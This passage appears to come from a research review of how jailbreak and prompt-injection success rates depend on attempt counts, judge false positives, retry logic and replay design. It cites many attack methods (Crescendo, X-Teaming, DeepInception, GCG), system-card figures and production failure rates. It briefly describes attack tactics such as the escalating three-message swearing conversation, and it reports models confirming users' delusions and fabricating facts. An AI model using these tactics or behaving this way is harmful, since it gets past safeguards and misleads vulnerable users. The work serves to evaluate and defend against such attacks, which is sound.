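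A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat gave one attack a single response per request and the other 392. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of text to add to the request, and the researchers judged one response after 500 search steps. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control the model's randomness. It generated eight responses for each of 49 combinations of settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392 for the judge. The reported success rates were 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

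Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from these figures which attack is more effective. As a fairer test, they suggest giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 chances too, using text strings from different stages of its search. The effort would still be unequal, because each stage takes computation that asking again doesn't require.

They then tested whether the settings made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each combination of settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. The average barely changed, but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with these small chances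 succeeded at least once.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of science fiction, succeeded on 32% of goals with one response each. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. With both limited to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. The new limit also reduced the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

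Papers use the names of these statistics inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all goals. Only the second measure requires one template to work on many goals for a high score.

### Asking the same question again

An attacker might succeed just by repeating an unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from an earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, which used a different judge, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%.

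That 83% makes the sophisticated jailbreaks look unimpressive, but it is a weaker measure of how well the model resists harmful requests. A temperature of 2.0 makes a model's output unusually random, and many of the 160 requests were harmless, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. In the earlier study, the model had already answered 31% of them on the first try.

Angell and colleagues ran a more demanding test, also without a jailbreak, using 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful questions. They compared one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0.

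| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the change in temperature rather than the extra attempts. But Angell and colleagues also found that the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily as they took more samples from the same model at the same temperature.

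Every answer in this experiment came from a fresh conversation with a single message, so a long conversation could not have weakened the model's safety training. Llama-3.1-8B still gave a harmful answer to nearly three quarters of the requests. A high best-of-K rate in a multi-turn study is therefore not, by itself, evidence that long conversations weaken safety training.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 samples per request. Such a reversal can happen when one model's compliance is spread more evenly across requests than the other's. For example, one model might comply half the time with a tenth of all requests and never with the rest, while another complies 1% of the time with every request. The second model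 looks safer with one attempt per request, when the success rates are 5% and 1%, but with 100 attempts the rates are 10% and 63%.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. They used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. With only one response per request, none of the requests had succeeded under any of their three judging methods.

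| Judging method | One response | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

One of the researchers read the responses and found that about 42% of the requests seemed to have produced at least one real success. This check was informal, but it makes it unlikely that judge error explains the whole increase. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They do not establish how many of the additional successes were incoherent text that a judge marked as successful. The 100% figure clearly includes some of these, because a garbled reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success.

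### Judge errors over many responses

A search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is:

1 − (1 − f)^K

Even a 2% error rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false success over 50 responses when the target never complies. At 1%, the chance is still 39.5%.

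The formula for a single verdict can be extended to cover real violations as well. If each response has a true chance p of being a violation, the judge flags it with chance

m = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are again the judge's true and false positive rates. The measured best-of-K rate is then 1 − (1 − m)^K. Suppose p is 1%, the judge catches 90% of violations, and it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. Over 50 responses, the true rate is 39.5%, but the measured rate is about 77%.

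Missed violations distort the measured rate much less than false alarms do, because repeated attempts usually produce other violations that the judge can catch. If p is 10% and the judge misses half of all violations but raises no false alarms, 50 responses give a measured rate of 92% instead of the true 99.5%. A judge that works well enough for single responses can therefore be badly unsuited to a search, and its false positive rate is the figure to check first.

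Some judges make the same mistake repeatedly, so their errors aren't independent. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the answers back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when Qwen3-30B judged the responses. Among the Vicuna responses that their scoring model selected, 31 out of 50 merely translated the request back into English. A judge that counts such a response as a success will do so for almost any goal, even on the first attempt.

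False alarms could in principle account for much of Angell and colleagues' table too. With 10,000 responses per goal, a judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of goals. But the rate for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, so if the judge's errors fell evenly across the goals, it must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's acceptable responses. It may have made such errors more often on other models' responses.

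Researchers can reduce the problem by using a separate judge for the final verdict. When Chouldechova and colleagues used one model to select the most promising response and another to decide whether it succeeded, the success rate was modestly lower than when the same judge did both. Russinovich and colleagues read the highest-scoring Crescendo responses themselves to catch false successes.

### Rates for an attacker with K attempts

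If an attacker can realistically make 100 attempts and the judge is accurate, the best-of-100 rate is the right one to report, and an average over single attempts would understate the danger. Developers can partly control the number of attempts by limiting how fast people send requests or suspending accounts after repeated violations.

The attempts can also come from many people. Angell and colleagues note that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. But the chance in any individual conversation is still one in a million, however many requests the developer receives.

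Developers can serve both kinds of reader by publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, do this for prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attacks that Dziemian and colleagues studied. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports the computer-use results for Opus 4.6. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the more recent figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column below shows the rates that independent attempts would produce if every goal were equally hard.

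| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking of the models. The observed rate is below the ceiling in every row, as expected when some goals are harder than others. For Opus 4.5, the gap is small after ten attempts and large after 100, probably because attackers achieve the easier goals early and the remaining ones are hard to achieve even with repeated attempts. The Opus 4.6 rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

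Other developers publish less of this data. A later VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection in its GPT-5.5 card, while Google had published no such results for its Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI has since reported an average success rate of 3.77% for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol through tools and external content. Given that average, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts at each goal could succeed at least once on anywhere from 3.77% to about 44% of goals, depending on how difficulty varies among them.

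Retries can't raise a success rate of zero. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But testing can't establish whether a rate is zero or just very small. If 200 independent attempts at one goal all failed, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

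## How much success comes from retries and how much from the attacker's wording

An attacker can reach a high success rate through many retries or through effective wording. One way to separate these effects is to run the same attack with both a large and a small search budget. *MT-JailBench* makes this comparison for five multi-turn attacks, using the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

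### Five attacks under two budgets

Besides Crescendo, the researchers tested Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Chain of Attack plans a series of questions that get progressively closer in meaning to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door also plans a gradual series, and inserts an intermediate step after a refusal. ActorBreaker builds each conversation around an "actor" connected with the harmful goal. X-Teaming generates a persona, a context and a plan for each conversation, then adapts its messages as the conversation continues.

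Conversations had at most five turns. The attacker could send the target up to 50 messages per goal under the abundant budget and ten under the limited budget, which also allowed at most three retries per turn and no restarts. That left ActorBreaker with one actor instead of five, and X-Teaming with one strategy instead of ten. The table gives the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o, first according to the attack's own judge and then when three judges had to agree.

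| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its success rate when it used its own judge. Success rates also fell sharply on GPT-5, from 56.6% to 31.8% for X-Teaming and from 81.1% to 45.9% for Chain of Attack. Crescendo's success rate stayed within about five percentage points on all four targets. Its rise on GPT-4o was eight more behaviours out of 159, which is probably chance, since a smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker.

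Using five actors instead of one roughly doubled ActorBreaker's success rate, from 30.8% to 64.8%. If every behaviour had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five actors would have succeeded at least once on 84% of behaviours. The lower observed rate suggests that some behaviours were hard to elicit whichever actor the attack used.

For some attacks, the choice of judge mattered even more than the budget. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. This rule penalizes an attack that stops as soon as its own lenient judge records a success, because the attack can't continue toward a reply that the other two would accept. The budget still affects the ranking under this stricter rule. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming leads Crescendo with the abundant budget and trails it with the limited one.

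### Crescendo's retries

This comparison doesn't show whether Crescendo needs restarts, because it ran in a single conversation under both budgets. The abundant budget let it retry each turn up to ten times, and the limited budget up to three. Restarts do help it, as the gap between its average and best-of-ten rates on GPT-4 showed. In a separate test, *MT-JailBench* combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for retrying and ran the attack up to 15 times, dropping each behaviour once a run had succeeded on it. The success rate climbed to a high level within the first few runs.

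The extra retries may also have gone unused. This version of Crescendo retries a turn only when the judge gives the reply the lowest score, which means an outright refusal or a change of subject. If the target gives a vague or partial answer, the attack moves on. If the target is evasive five times in a row, the conversation ends after five messages, leaving the other 45 in the abundant budget unused.

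The limited budget still allows retries, so the limited rate is not a single-pass rate either. The bookshop chatbot from the earlier example accepts each of five necessary questions half the time, so a single pass succeeds 3.1% of the time. With at most ten questions and three retries per turn, the rate is 59%, and under the abundant budget it is 99.8%. Cutting the budget would therefore lower the success rate against this chatbot by about 40 percentage points. Crescendo's success rate barely fell when its budget was cut, so the real targets must have behaved differently. They may have refused outright only rarely, or the later rewordings may have worked no better than the first three. Crescendo's success rate with no retries could be close to the limited rate in the first case and well below it in the second.

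Even without retries, a success rate depends on whether a violation in any reply counts or only one in the last reply. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) tested how much this matters by taking conversations in which the judge had found a violation at some turn and checking whether the final reply was also a violation. For an attack called SEMA, between 10.9% and 30.8% of the successes disappeared, depending on the judge and the collection of goals. For another attack, TRACE, between 3.9% and 8.4% disappeared. Some of the lost successes may have been false alarms.

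### Swapping the parts of an attack

A different experiment in *MT-JailBench* provides evidence that wording matters. The researchers separated each attack into three parts, which write new messages, reword failed ones, and decide whether to retry or move on. They started with Crescendo, using GPT-4o as the target and a budget of 20 messages, and replaced one part at a time with its counterparts from the other attacks, keeping the best version before moving to the next part.

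Replacing the part that writes messages lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing the other two parts had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which had the higher success rates, write each message after reading the target's last reply. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that adapting to the replies may explain the difference, which seems plausible, but the message writers also differ in their instructions and the kinds of story they tell. The researchers also limited each rival attack to one plan, which makes the test of wording fairer but removes the variety that some of those attacks rely on.

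So Crescendo's success may owe more to fitting questions to each reply than to the number of tries. But how an attack handles retries may also matter. The researchers built a hybrid, CrescendoX, which writes new messages like Crescendo but handles retries like X-Teaming. It moves on only when a reply scores higher than every earlier one, and it rewrites failed messages using written feedback. CrescendoX had the same budget as Crescendo, and neither could restart, yet CrescendoX beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 models.

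| Target | Crescendo | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 24.5% |

The two versions differ only in when they retry and how they reword. Retries can therefore add more than 30 percentage points to Crescendo's success rate on some models, if the attacker uses them to improve evasive answers as well as to get past refusals. It is hard to separate the effect of retries from that of wording, because each retry is a chance to find better wording.

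### A three-message conversation with parts removed

An attacker's wording includes the messages that come before the forbidden request. Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of these earlier messages by removing messages from the swearing conversation with Llama-2 70B. The first message asks for a short history of English profanity, the second for a short history of "the f-word", and the third for a paragraph "using it". A reply again counts as compliance if it begins with "Sure".

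| Earlier messages | Request | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the f-word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity | History of the f-word | 99.99% |
| History of the f-word | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using "the f-word" | Under 1% |

If the attacker skips the first message, the second request has a 36.2% chance of succeeding and the third then has a 17.3% chance, so the whole conversation succeeds about 6% of the time. Including the first message raises that to about 99.9%.

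Retries can make up for much of this difference. If each new reply is independent of the last, an attacker who skips the first message but can erase refusals needs about 8.5 questions on average to get the paragraph, compared with three for the full conversation. An attacker who sends both opening messages but names the word in the last one, instead of using a pronoun, would need more than 100 tries at that last request. Retries can therefore make up for skipping the first message more easily than for naming the word.

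The researchers also varied how much of the model's own second answer stayed in the history, starting with its first sentence and adding the others one at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each addition, and most of all with the fourth sentence. But it still reached 100% without that sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. A sentence in which the model acknowledged that the word was controversial interrupted the rise, so the effect depended on the content of the added text as well as its length.

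When Bullwinkel and colleagues restored earlier turns, the model's internal representations shifted. They suggest this happens because no message contains explicitly harmful content, so the model continues to treat the exchange as harmless until it has complied.

The swearing experiment shows that earlier messages can matter, but it doesn't show how large their effect usually is. The chosen conversation already worked nearly every time, so removing a message could hardly have made compliance more likely. To estimate a typical effect, researchers would also have to remove messages from conversations that failed, where the earlier turns may have made no difference or made the model more likely to refuse. Counting replies that begin with "Sure" is also a weaker test than judging whether the model wrote the paragraph.

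### Replaying a saved conversation

In a replay test, researchers resend a saved sequence of user messages to a model. The result depends on what they do with the model's old replies.

If a replay keeps the old replies and regenerates only the last one, the model gets the same history as before, including every earlier agreement and none of the erased refusals. Suppose an attacker needed 40 questions to get the bookshop's chatbot through the first four steps, and the fifth question has a 50% chance of working. The saved conversation will then succeed in half of all replays. That is a fair estimate of how reliable the last step is, but it doesn't count the 40 questions needed to reach it.

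If the researchers generate every reply afresh, the model has to accept each message again. The replay rate would be 3.1% for the chatbot that accepts each of the five questions at random, and 100% for a chatbot whose answers depend only on the wording. Real escalation attacks are harder to replay because their messages refer to earlier replies. In one example from the Crescendo paper, the model lists some people's concerns about a topic, and the attacker asks what people worried about "the second concern" might say. A new reply may list different concerns or put them in another order. The saved message would then refer to a different concern, and the replay may fail because of a mismatch that a live attacker would have noticed and corrected.

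Testing the script on another model introduces a second variable, because the two models' safety training differs. A failure could then mean that the second model is more resistant, that the first success was lucky, or that the scripted messages no longer fit the second model's replies.

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a replay rate of this kind. Conversations that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 61% of the time, on average, when replayed on other models. That rate is high for messages written in response to a different model's replies, and it suggests that much of their effect comes from wording that works on several models. The 61% is not an estimate of how often the attack would succeed without adapting its messages, because the researchers replayed only conversations that had already worked.

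The size of this bias depends on how much scripts vary in quality. Suppose that attackers write their scripts in advance, try each one once and save the successes. If script i succeeds with chance sᵢ, good scripts are more likely to end up in the collection, and the expected replay rate on the same model is:

replay rate = (average of sᵢ²) / (average of sᵢ) = average of sᵢ + (variance of sᵢ) / (average of sᵢ)

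The replay rate is therefore at least as high as the success rate of a newly written script, and the two are equal only if every script is equally likely to work. If one script in ten always works and the others work 5% of the time, a new script succeeds 14.5% of the time, but saved scripts succeed in about 71% of replays. A high replay rate shows that the collection contains reliable attacks, which a developer needs to know, but it doesn't show how many scripts the attacker discarded to find them.

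### Single prompts against whole conversations

Comparing single prompts with conversations isolates the effect of the extra turns only if both use the same goals, comparable wording and the same number of attempts.

Multi-turn attacks can have a much higher success rate than single-turn attacks even if the conversation itself doesn't help the attacker, because they allow more tries. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reported a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% over one. Its attacker rewrote the prompt after each failure and stopped at the first success, so it had up to five tries per goal in the multi-turn setting and one in the single-turn setting. Five independent tries with an average success rate of 35% would succeed at least once on up to 88% of goals, depending on how much the goals vary in difficulty.

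Cisco's tests of 15 closed models have a similar problem. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The smaller number of attacks makes the multi-turn rates less precise but doesn't bias them. The number of chances within each attack could bias the comparison, because a single prompt gets one reply, while Conley and Chang define a multi-turn attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt its messages over several turns. It is unclear how that definition fits with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation.

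The table shows the success rate each multi-turn attack would have if it were only five independent attempts, each succeeding at the model's single-prompt rate. The number five is an assumption.

| Model | Single prompts | Five independent chances | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
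| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 87.5% | 7.9% |

For several models, the extra chances alone could account for most of the increase. The close matches may be coincidental, since the prompts and the conversations were different attacks and an escalating conversation doesn't give the model five equal chances to fail. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed far less often in the multi-turn tests than in the single-turn tests, which is the clearest sign that the tests differ in content as well as in number of chances. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. They also chose some prompts for their high success rates, and they warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies.

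They also grouped the multi-turn attacks by strategy. Of the five families, gradual escalation had the lowest average success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. The difference may reflect wording, because if long conversations weakened models' refusals regardless of content, there would be no obvious reason for role-play to do better than escalation. However, the strategies may also have differed in length.

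Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells Cisco AI Defense, a security product, and says in its summary of the study that the methods and findings are meant to inform the capabilities of products like it. Cisco also argues there that if no model can withstand repeated attacks, companies need protection outside the model, which is what it offers. This interest is a reason to look closely at the step from high attack success rates to claims about how models "collapse", though not to dismiss the measurements.

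Equal attempts at test time don't guarantee a fair comparison either. *MultiBreak* gave saved multi-turn dialogues and single prompts one attempt each on the same harmful goals, and the dialogues did better. But the dialogues came from a collection of jailbreaks that an earlier search had already found to be successful, while a model trained to write adversarial prompts generated the single prompts for the comparison.

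*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer match. The researchers wrote each attack as one long prompt and divided the same text into several messages. The attacks replaced harmful words with innocent ones and included instructions for decoding them. The researchers tested 382 attacks on eight models and labelled the replies by hand. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided versions 24.1%. Among attacks the model understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

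Splitting the text across turns therefore made only a modest difference on average, much smaller than the gaps in most comparisons of single prompts with adaptive attacks. These attacks used fixed messages, left any refusals in the conversation, and relied on coded instructions rather than gradual escalation, so Crescendo might benefit more from being spread over several turns.

The differences are also larger for some individual models than on average. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Against GPT-3.5, none worked only as a conversation. Gibbs and colleagues take this as evidence that the two formats expose different weaknesses, though some of the disagreement could be luck. Either way, trying both formats on Claude 3 Opus would have produced over 70% more successes than using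 single prompts alone.

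## How often ordinary conversations drift without an attacker

Jailbreak studies cover conversations in which someone wants forbidden output, so researchers need other data to measure how often models produce it in ordinary conversations. Some have sampled real traffic, while others have simulated users or compared fixed scripts with adaptive ones. In the best traffic data, well under 1% of replies contain forbidden output, but the data don't show whether that rate rises as a conversation gets longer.

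Long conversations can also go wrong without producing forbidden output. A chatbot may flatter the user, forget an instruction or make up a fact. People call all of these drift, but studies of escalation attacks count only forbidden output. In the bookshop example, they would count revealing the murderer but not praising a customer's bad theory. The distinction matters because the other failures are often much more common.

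### OpenAI's production traffic

The most direct figures come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026 and had another model check the last reply in each sample for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates are therefore per reply, not per conversation. The data exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. These exclusions don't remove people who were trying to jailbreak the model.

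OpenAI also tests its models on real prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures on those prompts with its failures in production.

| Type of failure | Per 100,000 replies in production | Per 100,000 replies to the selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5,700 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2,900 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0 |
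| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1,300 |

The two wrongdoing categories are closest to what most jailbreak benchmarks test. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing about once in 6,300 replies. On the selected prompts, it did so about 180 times as often, even though these prompts came from real traffic and nobody was adapting them to GPT-5.4.

The selected prompts don't reliably show the direction of change either. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in production but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts.

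The production sample includes attackers, so its true failure rate is probably higher than the rate in its ordinary conversations alone. The measured rate also depends on the grader. For self-harm, wrongly flagging just four acceptable replies in 100,000 could account for the entire measured rate. The same study found that GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts as true in 322 replies per 100,000, about 20 times as often as it helped with violent wrongdoing.

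Turning these figures into a rate per conversation requires an assumption about how failures cluster. If each of 20 replies independently had a 15.9 in 100,000 chance of failing, the conversation would have a 0.3% chance of at least one failure. The real rate is probably lower, because one conversation about a dangerous subject may contain several failures.

Williams and colleagues don't break the rates down by conversation length, so their figures don't show whether conversations drift. An average of 15.9 per 100,000 could come from the same rate throughout a conversation, or from a rate of 5 for the 90% of replies that come early in conversations and 114 for the 10% that come late.

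### Sensitive subjects and long chats

OpenAI has also published estimates of how often conversations reach a few specific subjects. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

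These estimates give a rough idea of the second factor, the chance that the model crosses the line once a conversation gets there. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5's reasoning model had 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies between August and November 2025. About 50 messages per 100,000 showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If both figures described the same traffic, and every failure came in reply to such a message, the model would have failed about one time in nine when the subject came up. The first figure, however, covers replies from a single model and may include some false alarms, while the second covers messages across ChatGPT. The calculation is too crude to use as an estimate, but it shows that a low overall failure rate is compatible with a high rate among the people who most need the safeguard.

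Two months after its August 2025 post about safeguards weakening in long interactions, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations. It also reported that a new version of GPT-5 held up better than before as conversations about self-harm instructions grew longer, which is some evidence that earlier versions did weaken with length. But OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that error rates on its difficult tests don't represent average traffic.

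A model may also fail late in a long conversation because it misses warning signs spread across many turns, even if its willingness to refuse hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says warning signs can be spread out in this way.

### Claude conversations without malicious users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to screen and classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. It excluded users who showed malicious intent, which brings the sample closer to the definition of an ordinary conversation. The most common severe problem was what the paper calls reality distortion potential, which includes confirming a user's delusions and providing fabricated information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

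This rate measures flattery and false information, so it can't be used as the ordinary rate of forbidden output. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures for similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mirrored or reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 replies per 100,000, while Sharma and colleagues' figure is equivalent to 76 conversations per 100,000. A conversation contains many replies, and the two teams used different definitions and models.

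Sharma and colleagues describe something that looks like drift. They sorted conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into groups and found that most groups escalated. In one group, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them, Claude confirmed the suspicion, and it grew into elaborate conspiracies over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. But they looked only at conversations they had already flagged, so their finding doesn't measure how often equally long conversations about the same suspicions stay sensible. The users' claims also became more extreme, so Claude may have been responding to harder messages rather than becoming more willing to agree.

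### Public chat logs

Researchers outside AI companies usually have to work with public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023, collected on websites where people try out and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 777,453 of its English conversations and found that users tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. That makes the collection a poor sample of ordinary use. It also contains few long conversations, since the English ones average fewer than two exchanges.

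WildChat is closer to everyday use. It contains conversations that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The first release covers about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and later releases are larger.

It is hard to remove attackers from such a log without also removing conversations needed to measure ordinary drift. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations that excluded those labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable and those that ended in an immediate refusal. These exclusions suit a study of failures in normal work, but the sample can't give an ordinary rate for sexual content, because the filter removes conversations in which the model produced it. Excluding immediate refusals also removes cases in which the model didn't drift.

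The larger WildChat-4.8M has the same problem. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its public version contains 3.20 million conversations because its creators removed 1.54 million toxic ones, almost a third of the total. A filter for studying drift in ordinary conversations should be based only on what the user wanted, preferably judged only from the messages before the model's first violation.

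Rates are much higher when researchers look for toxic language instead of forbidden content. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations from five chatbot platforms and found toxic model replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of them, depending on the detector. Toxicity here includes rude or disrespectful comments, so an insulting limerick written at the user's request could count.

Old chat logs can help estimate how often new models fail. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations, had current OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and graded the results. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rates were within a factor of about three of the production rates on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. But about 67% of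 the conversations had no more than two user messages, so the result is weak evidence that the method is accurate for long chats.

### Simulated users with no forbidden goal

Researchers can choose what a simulated user wants and how long it keeps talking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used GPT-5 to simulate users who wanted help with coding or writing, talked through emotional problems, or discussed the nature of AI. GPT-5 held 100 conversations on each subject with Qwen 3 32B, an open model.

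The researchers recorded Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and measured how far they moved from the pattern typical of its assistant persona. The activations stayed close to that pattern in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the model, so this is evidence that the subject of a conversation can change a model's internal state without an attack. However, a model's activations could move far from the pattern while it still refused a dangerous request, so this drift doesn't in itself count as a violation.

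Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured a different kind of drift and found that it levelled off. They compared the next words that a model was likely to write with those that GPT-4.1 was likely to write after the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. If D_t is the divergence at turn t, they fitted the change to the next turn with

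D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

When b is negative, divergence tends to shrink when it is large and grow when it is small. The average change is zero at the equilibrium, D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, D* was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6.

A negative b is weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back. If divergence were just random noise around a fixed level, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be about −1 without any correcting force. Divergence also stayed within a narrow band, which is stronger evidence, but the conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns.

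The result also concerns forgotten instructions, which Dongre and colleagues distinguish from drift away from a model's intended values. In one task, the model had to keep writing three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style. In the other, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline, so the measured drift was in the simulated user. A model that settles at a stable distance from GPT-4.1 could be either safe or unsafe.

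### Fixed scripts beside adaptive probing

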